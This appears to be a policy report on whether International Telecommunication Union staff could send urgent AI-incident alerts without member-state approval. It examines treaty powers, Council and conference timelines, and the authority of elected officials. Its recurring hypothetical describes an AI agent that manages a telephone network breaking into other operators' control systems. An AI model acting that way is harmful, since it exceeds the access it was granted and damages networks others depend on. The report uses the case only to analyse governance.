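# Can the International Telecommunication Union Send Urgent AI Alerts Without Asking Its Member States?

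## What is the ITU, and what would count as an urgent AI alert?

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications and digital technology. It was founded in 1865 to coordinate telegraph signals and joined the UN system in 1949 (Alexander, *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, 2026). Its members and staff divide up the radio spectrum so that one country's transmitters do not interfere with another's, register satellite orbits, write standards that let networks connect across borders, and help poorer countries build networks. It has 194 member states. ITU (2024) also counted 882 Sector Members (companies and other organisations that pay to take part in the technical work), 170 academic members and 296 associates.

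The ITU has worked on AI since 2017. In ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), the Secretary-General counted more than 100 AI activities across the organisation, and over 470 AI standards and related publications finished or in development. The ITU also shares the secretariat of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that opened in Geneva in July 2026, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Unlike standards, courses and conferences, an alert that an AI system is doing damage right now cannot wait for a committee. Whether ITU staff could send one without first asking 194 governments depends on who in the organisation holds which powers.

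### Who decides and who acts

The Plenipotentiary Conference is the ITU's "supreme organ" under Article 7 of the ITU Constitution. Delegations from all the member states meet there every four years to set general policy and spending limits, amend the founding treaties, and elect the Council and the senior officials. The latest conference ran in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. Delegations from 179 states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the formal record of what the conference adopted, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

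The Council governs the ITU between conferences. Its 48 seats are divided among member states by region, with 13 for Africa, 13 for Asia and Australasia, 9 for the Americas, 8 for Western Europe, and 5 for Eastern Europe and Northern Asia (ITU, *The election process explained*, 2025). Article 10 lets the Council act for the conference, but only with the powers the conference has delegated to it. The Council also controls the money that the staff spend.

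The Council's 2026 session gives some idea of how members supervise staff in practice. The Council "noted" the Secretary-General's report on AI, which was all the report had asked it to do (ITU, 2026). A request for extra money was submitted separately. Delegates did not need to approve the hundred or so activities one by one because earlier resolutions already covered the work. Member-state approval in the ITU can mean a vote on a particular act or a general instruction given years before.

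The ITU does its technical work in three branches called Sectors: radiocommunication, standardization and development. All three are organized in much the same way. Government delegations meet every few years in an assembly or conference to set the Sector's programme. Between these meetings, study groups of government and industry experts draft technical standards and reports, and an advisory group also meets. A permanent staff called the Bureau, led by an elected director, administers the Sector. Study Group 17 in the standardization Sector is already drafting standards on security threats to AI agents and on how such agents prove their identity. This work is fairly close to the subject of AI incidents, but a standard tells engineers how to build something and can't serve as an urgent alert.

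The radiocommunication Sector has two features that the other Sectors lack. Its world conference can revise a binding treaty, the Radio Regulations, whereas the development Sector's conferences can produce only resolutions, decisions, recommendations and reports. The Sector also has a Radio Regulations Board of 12 part-time members, who approve the detailed rules that the Bureau applies when it registers frequencies. They serve as individuals and may not take instructions from any government.

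The General Secretariat is the ITU's central staff. The Secretary-General directs it with the help of one deputy. These two and the three Bureau directors are the ITU's five elected officials. Each serves a four-year term and may hold the same post for at most two terms. They usually take office in the first quarter of the year after their election, so the officials elected in 2022 were still in office when the Doha conference closed.

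| Post | Elected in 2022 | Elected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary-General | Doreen Bogdan-Martin (United States) | Doreen Bogdan-Martin |
| Deputy Secretary-General | Tomas Lamanauskas (Lithuania) | Adel Darwish (Bahrain) |
| Director, Radiocommunication Bureau | Mario Maniewicz (Uruguay) | Eric Fournier (France) |
| Director, Standardization Bureau | Seizo Onoe (Japan) | Seizo Onoe |
| Director, Development Bureau | Cosmas Zavazava (Zimbabwe) | Nele Leosk (Estonia) |

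Under Articles 7 to 11 of the Constitution, the Council acts for the Plenipotentiary Conference, the Secretary-General is responsible to the Council for administration and finance, and the deputy is responsible to the Secretary-General. The Plenipotentiary Conference also elects the Bureau directors. Nothing in those articles makes them answerable to the Secretary-General, whose task is to "coordinate" the Union's activities, so a director looks more like an elected colleague than a subordinate. The Secretary-General, the deputy and the three directors sit on a Coordination Committee, which the Secretary-General chairs and which advises on external relations and public information, among other things. A draft alert would probably come before this committee.

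Articles 7 to 11 never mention alerts, but Article 8 allows the Plenipotentiary Conference to deal with any other telecommunication question "as may be necessary". Article 11 gives the Secretary-General no such general power, so any authority not assigned elsewhere remains with the members. Article 27 forbids ITU officials and staff to seek or accept instructions from any government or other authority outside the ITU. This protects the Secretary-General from instructions from individual governments, but not from the Council, which is part of the ITU.

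### How the rules rank

The ITU's organs operate under three layers of treaty law, all binding on the member states. The Constitution is the basic instrument, and the Convention complements it with more detailed provisions. The third layer, the Administrative Regulations, consists of the International Telecommunication Regulations and the Radio Regulations. Under Article 4, the Constitution prevails if it conflicts with either of the other layers, and the Convention prevails over the Regulations.

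The Convention, the middle layer, contains the detail that matters most for alerts, including the full list of what each official may do. Article 11 of the Constitution refers to the Convention for the Secretary-General's functions, and Articles 16, 20 and 24 do the same for the three directors in a single sentence each. This report cites the Convention's provisions only where another document states them, so its account of the officials' powers is incomplete. A smaller uncertainty is whether delegates in Doha, who had the power to amend both treaties, did so. CircleID reported on 28 November that only authorised ITU users could open the provisional Final Acts. The article numbers here are from the Constitution as it stood before that conference.

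Resolutions rank below the treaties, so a conference can use one to give the staff a task only if the task is compatible with the treaties. The ITU's AI mandate rests on resolutions, and members were slow to grant it. According to the advocacy group Public Knowledge, delegates at one Plenipotentiary Conference before 2022 could not agree on the scope of the ITU's AI work and adopted no resolution, though the group observed that informal work could continue. The 2022 conference in Bucharest adopted Resolution 214, on AI and telecommunications. USCIB, an American business association that had been wary of the ITU moving into AI, supported an approach limited to what AI could do for telecommunications. This history makes the resolution a weak basis for judging the dangers of AI in general.

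CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution* reports that before Doha the United States proposed to prohibit ITU work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics. The ITU's mandate over AI is therefore in dispute, and so is its expertise in judging AI incidents. This report is about who has the authority to send an alert and how fast it could go out, rather than either of those disputes.

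### Four acts under one word

In this report, an AI alert is a message about an AI system that is itself the source of danger. The ITU already works on AI and early warning in another sense, where AI helps to deliver the warning. Under a UN initiative called Early Warnings for All, it coordinates a group on how AI can help warn people of hazards, and it has built an AI-powered map of places that mobile alerts cannot reach.

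In a hypothetical case, a telephone company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision, to manage its network. The agent starts breaking into the control systems of other operators, some of them abroad, and one country's cybersecurity agency notices.

The ITU's smallest possible role is to relay a message that the agency has written for other governments. ITU staff forward it word for word under the agency's name, without adding any judgement of their own. They must check that the message is genuine, but the agency answers for its contents. A relay therefore requires little authority beyond the sender's consent and a channel that the staff may use for the purpose.

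In a notice, the ITU publishes facts in its own name, without assessing the danger or advising anyone what to do. In the invented case, it might state that four operators in three countries had reported intrusions since Monday, and that all four attributed them to the same agent. The ITU would be responsible for the accuracy of that statement. Article 1 offers some support for notices, because one of the ITU's purposes is to "collect and publish information concerning telecommunication matters". That plainly covers intrusions into telephone networks, but it would be much harder to apply to an AI system that helped someone design a pathogen. Giving the organisation a purpose also doesn't give a particular official the power to act on it, and that official would still need to know whether a government or company must agree before the ITU names it.

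The ITU issues a warning when it gives governments its own assessment of a danger, such as that the agent will probably spread, or advises action, such as that operators should disconnect it. Operators that follow the advice may lose service for a day, the agent's developer may lose customers, and if the assessment was wrong they will all blame the ITU. Governments may also object on principle, since the Constitution opens by recognising "the sovereign right of each State to regulate its telecommunication". The treaty also says that the ITU is to promote measures for "the safety of life" through the cooperation of telecommunication services, and that the development Sector may offer advice on technical and regulatory issues. A lawyer could argue that these provisions allow warnings, though neither seems close to authorising a director to tell 194 governments to switch something off. A warning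 needs an official with recognised authority to judge, and preferably members who have accepted beforehand that this official will sometimes be wrong.

A declaration is a formal finding that an emergency exists, with consequences set in advance by rules. For example, if the rules required every member state to report affected systems within 24 hours of the finding, and operators to cut AI agents off from network controls, the Secretary-General's finding would trigger those duties. However sound the Secretary-General's judgement, the states concerned must have accepted such obligations first. The instruments that bind ITU member states are the three layers of treaty law, which only conferences of member states can amend. A declaration therefore needs the most agreement from member states beforehand, but it might need none when it is issued if their rules left the finding to an official.

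The ITU can easily slip from one of these acts into another. If ITU staff add the word "critical" to the subject line of a relayed message, it becomes a warning. If they forward one government's alarm and hold back another's, recipients will draw conclusions from the choice. A workable test is to ask who must answer for the message if it proves wrong. The original sender must answer for a pure relay. The ITU must answer for the facts in a notice, and for a warning it must also answer for the judgement and for what people did because of it.

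### Where the time goes

An alert can be late for three separate reasons, and member-state approval has to do with only one of them.

The first delay is in finding out about the incident. The ITU operates neither the telephone networks nor the AI models, so its staff learn of an incident when a government, a company or a journalist tells them. If the developer of the runaway agent says nothing for nine days, no change to the ITU's procedures will shorten that delay. This problem prompted the 2026 calls for AI incident reporting.

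Deciding covers the time from the arrival of a usable report to permission to send. Staff may spend part of it checking facts, drafting, and consulting the other elected officials, all of which they would do even if no government had a say. Asking the members adds to that time. It can add almost nothing if the members have granted a standing authorization, which is permission given once, in advance, to act whenever stated conditions are met. It can add years if only the Plenipotentiary Conference can approve the alert and its latest meeting has just ended.

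The next step is to send the alert. The ITU can email 194 governments in seconds, but on a weekend the right person in each government may not read the message until Monday. The ITU has six official languages, so there will be a further delay if recipients need a translation, although the ITU now trains machine translation on its own documents, which should help.

Relaying information requires little decision-making, but the ITU can do it only if another party has found something out and is willing to share it. Issuing a warning requires analysis, which takes time no matter who signs the warning. Letting staff act without asking the member states would shorten only the decision, by however many days the members now take to answer.

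## How long do ITU member states take to decide?

ITU member states can adopt a text within a day if the right meeting is already in session. Otherwise they need at least weeks. In 2020 the chair of the Council gave its 48 members 24 days to answer a ballot by letter, and in 2026 the Council took 25 days to assemble for a three-hour extraordinary meeting. Member states will now have to wait until 2030 to settle any question that only an ordinary Plenipotentiary Conference can decide.

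If the cybersecurity agency in the invented case reported the runaway network agent to Geneva on Monday 7 December 2026, the members would have to start any decision process from the beginning. The Plenipotentiary Conference closed ten days before that date, and the Council had scheduled its last meeting of the year for 7 November.

### The Plenipotentiary Conference

The Constitution requires a Plenipotentiary Conference every four years, so the next one is due in late 2030. Under ITU's *General Rules of Conferences, Assemblies and Meetings of the Union*, the host government sends invitations a year before the opening. The Secretary-General then asks member states for proposals, which are due at least four months before the conference, and circulates them at least two months before it. These periods come from the 2019 edition of the rules, which delegates in Bucharest or Doha could have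 changed. Preparations for Doha stayed close to this schedule. ITU's *Plenipotentiary Conference (PP-26)* (2025), a letter to all member states about the arrangements, went out 364 days before the opening. If the next conference opens in November 2030, proposals will be due that July.

Member states can still submit proposals after the four-month deadline. The Secretary-General must circulate late proposals as soon as practicable, and a delegation can submit a new one during the conference if its head or deputy head signs it. A government alarmed by an AI incident in October 2026 could have brought a draft resolution to Doha. But governments that had no time to consult their ministries would have had an easy reason to postpone it. Amendments to the Constitution have an earlier deadline.

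Rule 44 bars ITU elected officials and staff from submitting proposals, although the Secretary-General may send the conference reports. A Secretary-General who wanted authority to issue AI warnings would have to describe the problem in a report and then find a government willing to propose the remedy.

Members can also hold an extraordinary Plenipotentiary Conference with a restricted agenda. Article 8 of the Constitution allows the preceding ordinary conference to call one. Otherwise, two-thirds of the member states must individually request it from the Secretary-General, or the Council must propose it and two-thirds of the member states must approve. Either of these routes would need 130 of the 194 member states, which is a high threshold given that 158 signed the last conference's Final Acts.

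Article 8 sets no time limit for collecting the requests. The General Rules contain no shorter invitation period for an extraordinary conference, so on a literal reading the host would still have to invite governments a year ahead. On that reading, even if 130 requests reached Geneva on 7 December 2026, delegates would meet in December 2027 at the earliest. Members could use this procedure to give the staff a new mandate after a disaster, but it is too slow to help during one.

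### What delegates decided in Doha

Members last had a chance to give staff a mandate for AI alerts at the conference of 9 to 27 November 2026. The public summaries contain no sign that they did.

Member states also had a lot of other work to do. In a briefing before the conference, the Caribbean Telecommunications Union (CTU, 2025) explained that a Plenipotentiary Conference has three weeks for treaty amendments, a strategic plan, a financial plan and elections to 65 posts and seats. More than 3,000 delegates took part.

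*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reported that delegates agreed to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support international standards and best practices, and help developing countries build skills. *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (Arete News, 2026) described the outcome as an expansion of the ITU's AI work, but it looks like more of the work that the ITU already did. Standards for secure AI may prevent some incidents, but they don't make anyone at the ITU responsible for telling governments when one has begun.

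Another item comes closer to giving staff the power to raise an alarm about software. According to Gibson, delegates agreed to support "resilient, comprehensive emergency and disaster systems for all hazards" and to identify urgent connectivity needs for humanitarian assistance. The item is about helping countries build emergency systems and restoring communications in disaster areas, so it would be a stretch to find that power in it, although a lawyer could argue that an AI agent disabling telephone networks is a hazard like any other.

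The Final Acts were not yet public at the end of November and may contain more than the summaries do. CircleID noted that the ITU's closing announcement left out how delegates had resolved the disputes over Internet governance. These accounts also omit the outcome of the American proposal to prohibit ITU work supporting AI governance. If delegates adopted some version of it, ITU staff would find it harder to defend a warning about an AI system as part of their job.

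Of the 179 states that attended, 21 did not sign the Final Acts. Only delegates with formal powers from their governments may sign, so these states did not necessarily object to the contents.

### Voting and consensus

Each member state has one vote at Plenipotentiary Conferences, world conferences, Sector assemblies and study group meetings, and one in any consultation by correspondence. A state that owes at least two years' contributions cannot vote until it reduces its debt below that amount.

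The formal procedure can be fast. A proposal needs the support of one other delegation before the meeting discusses it. The meeting then decides, "if necessary by a vote". More than half of the accredited delegations with voting rights must be present, and a proposal passes if more delegations vote for it than against it.

Under these thresholds, a resolution can pass with few votes. If all 179 states in Doha had accreditation and voting rights, 90 delegations made a quorum. (Nearly all could evidently vote, since Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed* reports 173 votes cast in the Secretary-General's re-election.) With 90 delegations present and 45 abstaining, a vote of 23 to 22 would have carried a resolution on behalf of 194 countries. One more abstention would have forced the chair to postpone the matter to a later meeting.

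A majority can also end a debate early. Any delegation may move to close the debate. The chair then hears at most one speaker for the motion and two against before putting it to a vote. If the motion passes, the chair immediately calls a vote on the proposal. Delegates normally vote by a show of hands, though two delegations can demand a roll call and five can demand a secret ballot. The text of a resolution still needs a second reading before it is final, but the whole process could be completed in a day or two.

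In practice, delegates prefer consensus. The chair asks whether anyone objects to a text and, if nobody does, declares it adopted. If someone objects, the text usually goes to a smaller group, which rewrites it until the objector stops opposing it, even if they still dislike it, or the sponsors give up. Ahmad AlMuslemani, who chaired the three-week Doha conference, said it had ended in consensus on its strategic decisions.

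Consensus is attractive for alerts because a warning achieves something only if governments act on it. A government that had voted against giving staff the power to warn could use that vote as an excuse to ignore the first warning, while one that had let the resolution pass without objection would find it harder to complain.

A few governments can hold up everyone else, and a failure to agree can delay a decision for years because the Plenipotentiary Conference meets so rarely. When delegates at an earlier conference could not agree on the scope of the ITU's AI work, they adopted no resolution on it, and their next chance was four years away.

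Member states can reach consensus quickly when none of them feels strongly about the outcome. In October 2022, delegates in Bucharest chose Doha for the 2026 conference by consensus on a Tuesday morning (ITU, 2022). The Council spent more than one meeting on the venue of the next world radiocommunication conference. ITU's *Summary Record of the Seventh Plenary Meeting* (2025) lists the venue for 26 June as an item continued from earlier. By the following spring, ITU staff had inspected the proposed venue in Shanghai and sent China a draft host agreement.

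Disagreement over rules that governments must apply at home can last much longer. CircleID reported that the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, opposed new negotiations on the International Telecommunication Regulations, citing the divisions at a 2012 conference on the treaty. Before Doha, some member states still wanted to renegotiate the treaty, while others wanted to stop reviewing it.

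### The conferences of the Sectors

The Standardization Sector's assembly meets every four years and is next due in 2028. Members can call an additional assembly, and the procedure in Rules 24 to 29 illustrates how long 194 governments need just to agree to meet.

A government starts by writing to the Secretary-General with a proposed place and dates. Nothing more happens until at least a quarter of the 194 member states, or 49, have sent similar requests. There is no deadline for these requests, and this stage could last months. Suppose, however, that all 49 arrive on 7 December 2026.

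The Secretary-General must inform every member state immediately and ask for replies within six weeks, by 18 January 2027. If a majority accepts both the place and the dates, the assembly will go ahead. Otherwise, the Secretary-General reports the replies and asks for a final answer on the disputed points within another six weeks. That takes the procedure to 1 March, even if the secretariat counts the first replies and sends the second letter on 18 January.

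At this point in the procedure, the members have only agreed to hold a meeting. The General Rules also require the Secretary-General to send invitations a year before an assembly opens. If that applies to an additional assembly, as the wording suggests, delegates would meet in January 2028 at the earliest, or in March if members had disagreed about the venue. The ordinary assembly would be due later that year. The Council can start the procedure itself, without the need to find 49 governments, but all the later steps would still apply.

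Six weeks is short by the standards of the ITU's treaties. When a state outside the United Nations applies to join the ITU between Plenipotentiary Conferences, the ITU Constitution gives members four months to reply before they count as abstaining.

The General Rules leave the method of counting the majority to No. 47 of the Convention. This report does not cover that provision, so it remains unclear whether an unanswered letter counts as a refusal. On the strictest reading, 98 governments would have to agree.

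The world radiocommunication conference normally meets every three to four years, and the next one is due at the end of 2027. It can revise the Radio Regulations, but only on matters related to its agenda, which members settle years ahead. Delegates at the 2019 conference recommended the agenda for the 2023 conference. The Council's chair put it to councillors in a June 2020 letter, ITU's *Consultations on outcomes of discussions of the Virtual consultation of councillors* (2020), and a majority of all member states then had to agree. A government that wanted a new duty to report dangerous AI systems on radio networks would have to start about four years before the conference that could adopt it.

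Other ITU conferences would not provide a faster decision. The Development Sector holds one world conference between Plenipotentiary Conferences, and the latest was in Baku in November 2025. A world conference to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations first needs a proposal to the Plenipotentiary Conference. The Radio Regulations Board could not help either, since its duties concern the use of frequencies.

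### The Council

The Council is the only body that can act for the whole membership at short notice. It still has 48 members after the Doha conference, where delegates elected the states for the 2027–2030 term on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *Türkiye Wins 143 Votes, Extends ITU Council Run to Seven Terms* (2026).

According to ITU's guide for new councillors (2023), the Council holds one nine-day ordinary session a year, but it can take decisions by correspondence between sessions and convene an extraordinary session in an emergency. The 2026 ordinary session closed on 8 May, so if an incident had occurred on 9 May, the next ordinary session would have been nearly a year away. The Council sometimes meets more than once a year. In 2019, it held an eleven-day session in June and an additional session on 27 September (ITU, *Resolutions, Decisions and Summary Records of the 2019 session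 of Council*, 2019).

#### By letter: the postponed assembly

The pandemic tested the Council's procedure for deciding by correspondence. India was to host the standardization assembly in late 2020 and proposed moving it to 23 February 2021. Councillors discussed this online from 9 to 12 June 2020 and concluded that the change of dates and several other items were urgent enough to decide by correspondence. The chair wrote to them on 26 June and gave them 35 days, until 31 July, to reply. The deadline fell 52 days after their discussion began.

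A wider consultation had to follow the Council's part because, as the ITU letter explained, the Convention requires a majority of all member states to agree to a change in an assembly's dates.

Within months the new dates had become unrealistic too. Councillors met online again from 16 to 20 November, and on 27 November the chair sent out a second ballot proposing 1 to 9 March 2022, in ITU's *Consultation by correspondence on outcomes of discussions of the second Virtual consultation* (2020). Members had 24 days to reply, until 21 December. The Council's decision needed only a simple majority of its members with voting rights, which meant 25 governments if all 48 could vote.

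The ballot shows how the ITU handles urgent business. It listed the new dates alongside the audited accounts, the theme for the next World Telecommunication Day and a request to write off 2.7 million Swiss francs in interest and bad debts. Councillors could vote yes, no or abstain on each item, using an online tool available only in English.

Nobody was in danger while the Council waited for these replies, so it could probably decide in less than 24 days. Neither letter mentions a minimum period, and a chair faced with a spreading attack might be able to set a deadline of two days, though 25 governments might not answer that quickly. An alert also might not need the second round, with all 194 governments, which a Convention rule about conferences required for the change of dates.

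#### In session: Ukraine and the Gulf

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. At its session in March, at most five weeks later, the Council adopted Resolution 1408, on what ITU calls "assistance and support to Ukraine for rebuilding their telecommunication sector".

The Council acted this quickly partly by luck, because its ordinary session happened to fall in March that year. In 2025 it met in June. On that calendar, the same resolution would have come almost four months after the invasion, unless someone had called an extraordinary session. The subject also suited a slower procedure, because rebuilding takes years, and the Council has returned to the resolution repeatedly. The documents listed by ITU (2023) include a proposal from Spain and 47 co-sponsors to update it, and Russia's written observations on that proposal. The Council amended the resolution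 in 2023 and was still receiving progress reports in 2026.

In spring 2026 councillors adopted another resolution during a crisis, this time about attacks on civilian telecommunications in Bahrain, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. It called for the ITU to assess the damage and report to the Council's November meeting. The revised interim report is dated 7 October in the list of Council documents (ITU, 2026), five months after the spring session closed. Members had already approved the work, and the ITU spent the time collecting and assessing the facts. An instruction to publish facts about an AI incident could be delayed in the same way.

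#### At short notice: the extraordinary session of August 2026

The Council's handling of the threat to the Doha conference is the best recent measure of its speed. At the spring session, with the region's security in doubt, ITU staff promised to review the situation four months before the conference opened. Several member states then put questions to the Secretary-General, and she asked the Council's chair, Bosun Tijani of Nigeria, to call an extraordinary session. ITU's *Convening of an Extraordinary session of the Council* (2026), his letter of 31 July, called a three-hour meeting for 25 August.

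Paperwork took some of those 25 days. The secretariat posted its assessment, ITU's *Preparation for the 2026 Plenipotentiary Conference* (2026), in English on 14 August and in the other five official languages on 19 August. Translation took nearly half of the eleven days between the report and the meeting.

Councillors decided on the day they met. RCC's *ITU Council Holds Extraordinary Session* (2026) reports that about 30 of them supported Doha. The alternative was Geneva in January 2027, at an extra cost of 1.51 million Swiss francs. The RCC, a regional body of communications administrations, is not a neutral source, since Russia, Belarus, Azerbaijan and Uzbekistan had submitted a paper through it in favour of staying in Qatar. ITU sent members a circular, *Outcome of the Extraordinary session of the Council* (2026), three days after the meeting.

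On the same timetable, councillors would meet about the runaway agent on 1 January 2027. That is probably too pessimistic, because in August the conference was still eleven weeks away and nobody needed to rush. The Council's rules or the Convention may set a minimum notice period, but an online meeting within a week might be possible if the chair wanted one.

The councillors kept the conference in Doha, but authorised the Secretary-General to cancel it and activate the Geneva plan if holding it there became unsafe or impossible. She was to take account of the UN security department's findings and act "in close coordination with the Council".

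This is very nearly a standing authorisation. The councillors fixed the condition, the source of expert advice and the consequence in advance, so that nobody would have to wait 25 days for another meeting if missiles started falling in November. The phrase about close coordination leaves some doubt whether the Secretary-General could have acted against the Council's wishes on the day. Under the General Rules, a conference can move only if a majority of the member states concerned agree, and the RCC does not explain in its account how the authorisation fitted with that rule. The Council was willing to let an official make an expensive decision on its behalf when the danger was easy to imagine and the alternative was ready. An authorisation for AI alerts would be harder to draft, because there is no equivalent of the UN's security department to certify that an AI system has become dangerous.

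### Study groups and standards

Study groups approve most of the ITU's technical standards, which the ITU calls Recommendations. Under the Constitution, each Sector's assembly or conference may set its own working methods. The standardization Sector has two procedures, the alternative approval process and the traditional approval process. The periods given here were in force after the March 2022 assembly, and the 2024 assembly may have changed them.

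The alternative process is the faster one, for technical texts without regulatory or policy implications:

1. A study group, or one of its working parties, agrees at a meeting that a draft is mature. The ITU's term for this is "consent".
2. The Bureau publishes the draft and opens a "last call" of four weeks, in which member states and Sector Members can comment.
3. If nobody raises a point of substance, the standard is approved.
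4. If somebody does, experts revise the draft and the Bureau opens an additional review of three weeks, or the draft goes back to the next study group meeting.

An uncontroversial standard can therefore pass a little over four weeks after consent, while a disputed one needs at least seven weeks, plus time for revision.

Texts with regulatory or policy implications go through the traditional process, in which governments have the final word:

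1. The study group "determines" at a meeting that the draft is ready.
2. The Bureau director announces that the group will be asked to approve it at a later meeting, and consults the member states. This takes about three months.
3. At least 70 per cent of the governments that reply must support considering the draft for approval.
4. At the later meeting the draft passes only if no member state present opposes it. A delegation that lacks instructions from its capital can ask for up to four more weeks.

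The shortest time is about three months from the first meeting, or four if a delegation asks for the extra weeks. A standard for when operators should disconnect an AI agent would almost certainly have regulatory implications, so it would have to take this slower route, where a single government could block it at the end. On both routes, the approval period starts only after experts have written the draft, and a draft that misses one study group meeting has to wait months for the next.

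An alert does not need a standard. Article 17 of the Constitution gives the standardization Sector the task of studying technical, operating and tariff questions and adopting recommendations on them, with the aim of standardizing telecommunications worldwide. A message reporting that four operators have suffered intrusions since Monday would not set a standard. ITU staff often write to governments without consulting a study group, as they did three days after the August session. These circulars deal with the ITU's own business, so they don't prove that staff may issue warnings, but they do show that the secretariat can write to members without going through a technical approval process.

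A standard could still be useful if experts prepared it before any incident, because a delay of four weeks or four months would then hardly matter. It might define a common format for alerts, so that a government's computers could sort them by urgency and check who sent them.

### The shortest times compared

The table assumes that the request arrives on 7 December 2026, with no conference or Council session in progress. The conference times follow from the treaties and the General Rules. The Council times are the fastest of the cases described above, and the Council might be able to act faster. The times in the last two rows start from a finished draft and a study group meeting.

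| Organ | Who must agree | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|
| Plenipotentiary Conference, ordinary | Majority of delegations voting | Almost four years (late 2030) |
| Plenipotentiary Conference, extraordinary | 130 states to call it, unless the previous conference did; then a majority of delegations voting | About a year, if the normal invitation period applies |
| World radiocommunication conference | Majority of delegations voting, on matters related to the agenda | About a year (end of 2027); about four years for a new agenda item |
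| Additional standardization assembly | 49 states or the Council to request it; a majority of states to accept it; then a majority of delegations voting | Six weeks to call it, then about a year before it meets |
| Council, extraordinary session | Majority of councillors voting | 25 days (2026) |
| Council, by correspondence | Simple majority of Council members with voting rights, at most 25 | 24 days (2020) |
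| Study group, alternative process | No objection of substance from member states or Sector Members | About four weeks |
| Study group, traditional process | 70 per cent of the governments replying, then no opposition at the meeting | About three months |

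## What may the Secretary-General and the Bureau directors do on their own authority?

The Secretary-General can probably publish a factual notice about an AI incident on telecommunication networks without asking the member states. She has a much weaker case for issuing a warning, and no power to make a declaration. The powers of the three Bureau directors are less clear, because the Constitution contains almost nothing about them.

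No provision of the ITU Constitution deals with alerts, so any authority to send one has to come from general clauses. Lawyers cite paragraphs of the ITU's treaties by the numbers in the margin. No. 18, for example, is the paragraph of Article 1 about publishing information.

### The Secretary-General

Under Nos. 73 to 75, the Secretary-General directs the staff, coordinates the ITU's work and answers to the Council. If Doreen Bogdan-Martin were on a long flight when the cybersecurity agency's report reached Geneva on 7 December, her deputy, Tomas Lamanauskas, would perform her duties under No. 77, so the alert would not have to wait for her.

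No. 73 bis, which delegates added in 2006, also makes her "the legal representative of the Union". A legal representative normally signs contracts and appears in court for an organisation, and can do on its behalf only what the organisation itself may do. The clause therefore helps to establish who would act for the ITU, but does not expand what the ITU is allowed to do.

*Review of Management and Administration in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU)* (Tarasov and Achamkulangare, 2016), a report for the Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews how UN bodies are run, lists some of the functions the Convention gives the Secretary-General. She manages the ITU's resources as a whole, appoints and supervises staff, allocates the budget and coordinates the strategic plan. She must consult the Coordination Committee on many of these tasks. The listed functions are managerial and none concerns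 incidents, but the list is incomplete.

The inspectors also noticed that amendments to the treaties take effect only between the states that have ratified them, so different versions formally apply to different members. A government that never ratified the 2006 amendments could object that it had not accepted No. 73 bis. The objection would probably fail, because staff apply the latest text to everyone and the inspectors heard of only one government that had ever challenged this.

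She must answer to the Council for money, but that would hardly matter for a single alert. The General Secretariat told the inspectors that a page of an official document costs about 1,000 Swiss francs on average, including translation and printing. A two-page notice would therefore cost perhaps 2,000 francs. But a team that watched for AI incidents day and night would need posts and a budget, and the Council controls both.

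### The Bureau directors

According to ITU's *Election process PP22*, other UN agencies have just one elected head. The ITU also has three elected directors, and its Secretary-General has only limited control over them.

The inspectors Tarasov and Achamkulangare described the ITU's structure as "federal". They found that the directors had a high degree of autonomy, and warned that having five independently elected officials in an organisation of fewer than 800 regular staff could cause "delays and inertia". The five officials then in office disagreed, saying that the arrangement suited the technical differences between the Sectors and provided checks and balances. In the inspectors' survey of ITU staff, 41 per cent agreed or mostly agreed that the General Secretariat and the Bureaux coordinated sufficiently, and 25 per cent disagreed or mostly disagreed.

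The Joint Inspection Unit recommended a more unitary structure in 2001, without success, and in 2016 its inspectors found that members had little interest in another attempt. A 2023 ITU paper for a Council working group contains competing definitions of the slogan "One ITU". One would place the three Sectors under the supervision of the General Secretariat, while another would strengthen the existing structures. In a 2024 ITU paper on the organisation's transformation, staff were still promising the Council that they would improve internal coordination.

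The Secretary-General could apparently publish a notice about the runaway agent through the General Secretariat even if the director of the Standardization Bureau, whose study groups know the most about the security of AI agents, thought it premature. The Constitution would not let her order the director to publish it in the Bureau's name. She might also have trouble getting the Bureau's experts to check the facts, though her power to appoint and supervise staff would give her some influence over the Bureau's staff.

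The inspectors found that the Bureaux had their own staff for external communications, so a director could also put out a message before the Secretary-General had heard of the incident.

It is unclear whether a director may do so. Texts other than the Convention mention only some of the directors' functions, such as registering frequencies and consulting governments about draft standards. Under No. 137, development conferences give direction and guidance to the Development Bureau. The ITU General Rules require the Secretary-General to consult the director concerned before sending invitations to a Sector's assembly.

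These tasks follow established procedures. They suggest that directors routinely write to governments about their Sectors' work, and a notice from the Radiocommunication Bureau that an AI system was causing interference on a particular frequency band would look like an extension of that work. It is less clear which director would send a notice about intrusions into telephone companies, because the standardization Sector studies AI security, the development Sector has the function of raising awareness among decision-makers (No. 121), and some of the networks would be using radio. A director who acted alone might have to defend the notice to the other two directors as well as to the member states. The Convention may settle all this, so this report's account is less complete for the directors than for the Secretary-General.

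### The Coordination Committee

A cautious Secretary-General would show a draft notice to the Coordination Committee, which advises her and gives her practical assistance under No. 149. The committee's remit on administrative, financial and similar matters excludes anything that belongs exclusively to one Sector or to the General Secretariat, but the text does not apply this exclusion to external relations and public information. A director therefore could not keep a notice from the committee by arguing that the incident was purely a radio matter.

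The committee has no veto under the Constitution. But Tarasov and Achamkulangare report that, under Article 6 of the Convention, its members "shall endeavour to reach conclusions unanimously". The inspectors do not explain what the Secretary-General may do if the members try but cannot agree, or whether urgency makes a difference. The answer depends on the Convention, so this is the most important gap in what follows.

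The committee would also have to meet. The inspectors reviewed 22 of its meetings from 2012 to 2014, an average of one every seven weeks, and found that it spent much of its time creating, abolishing and regrading posts. The Secretary-General could easily wait longer for a regular meeting than the 25 days the Council needed to assemble in August 2026. The committee's five members could presumably talk by telephone the same day if they were willing.

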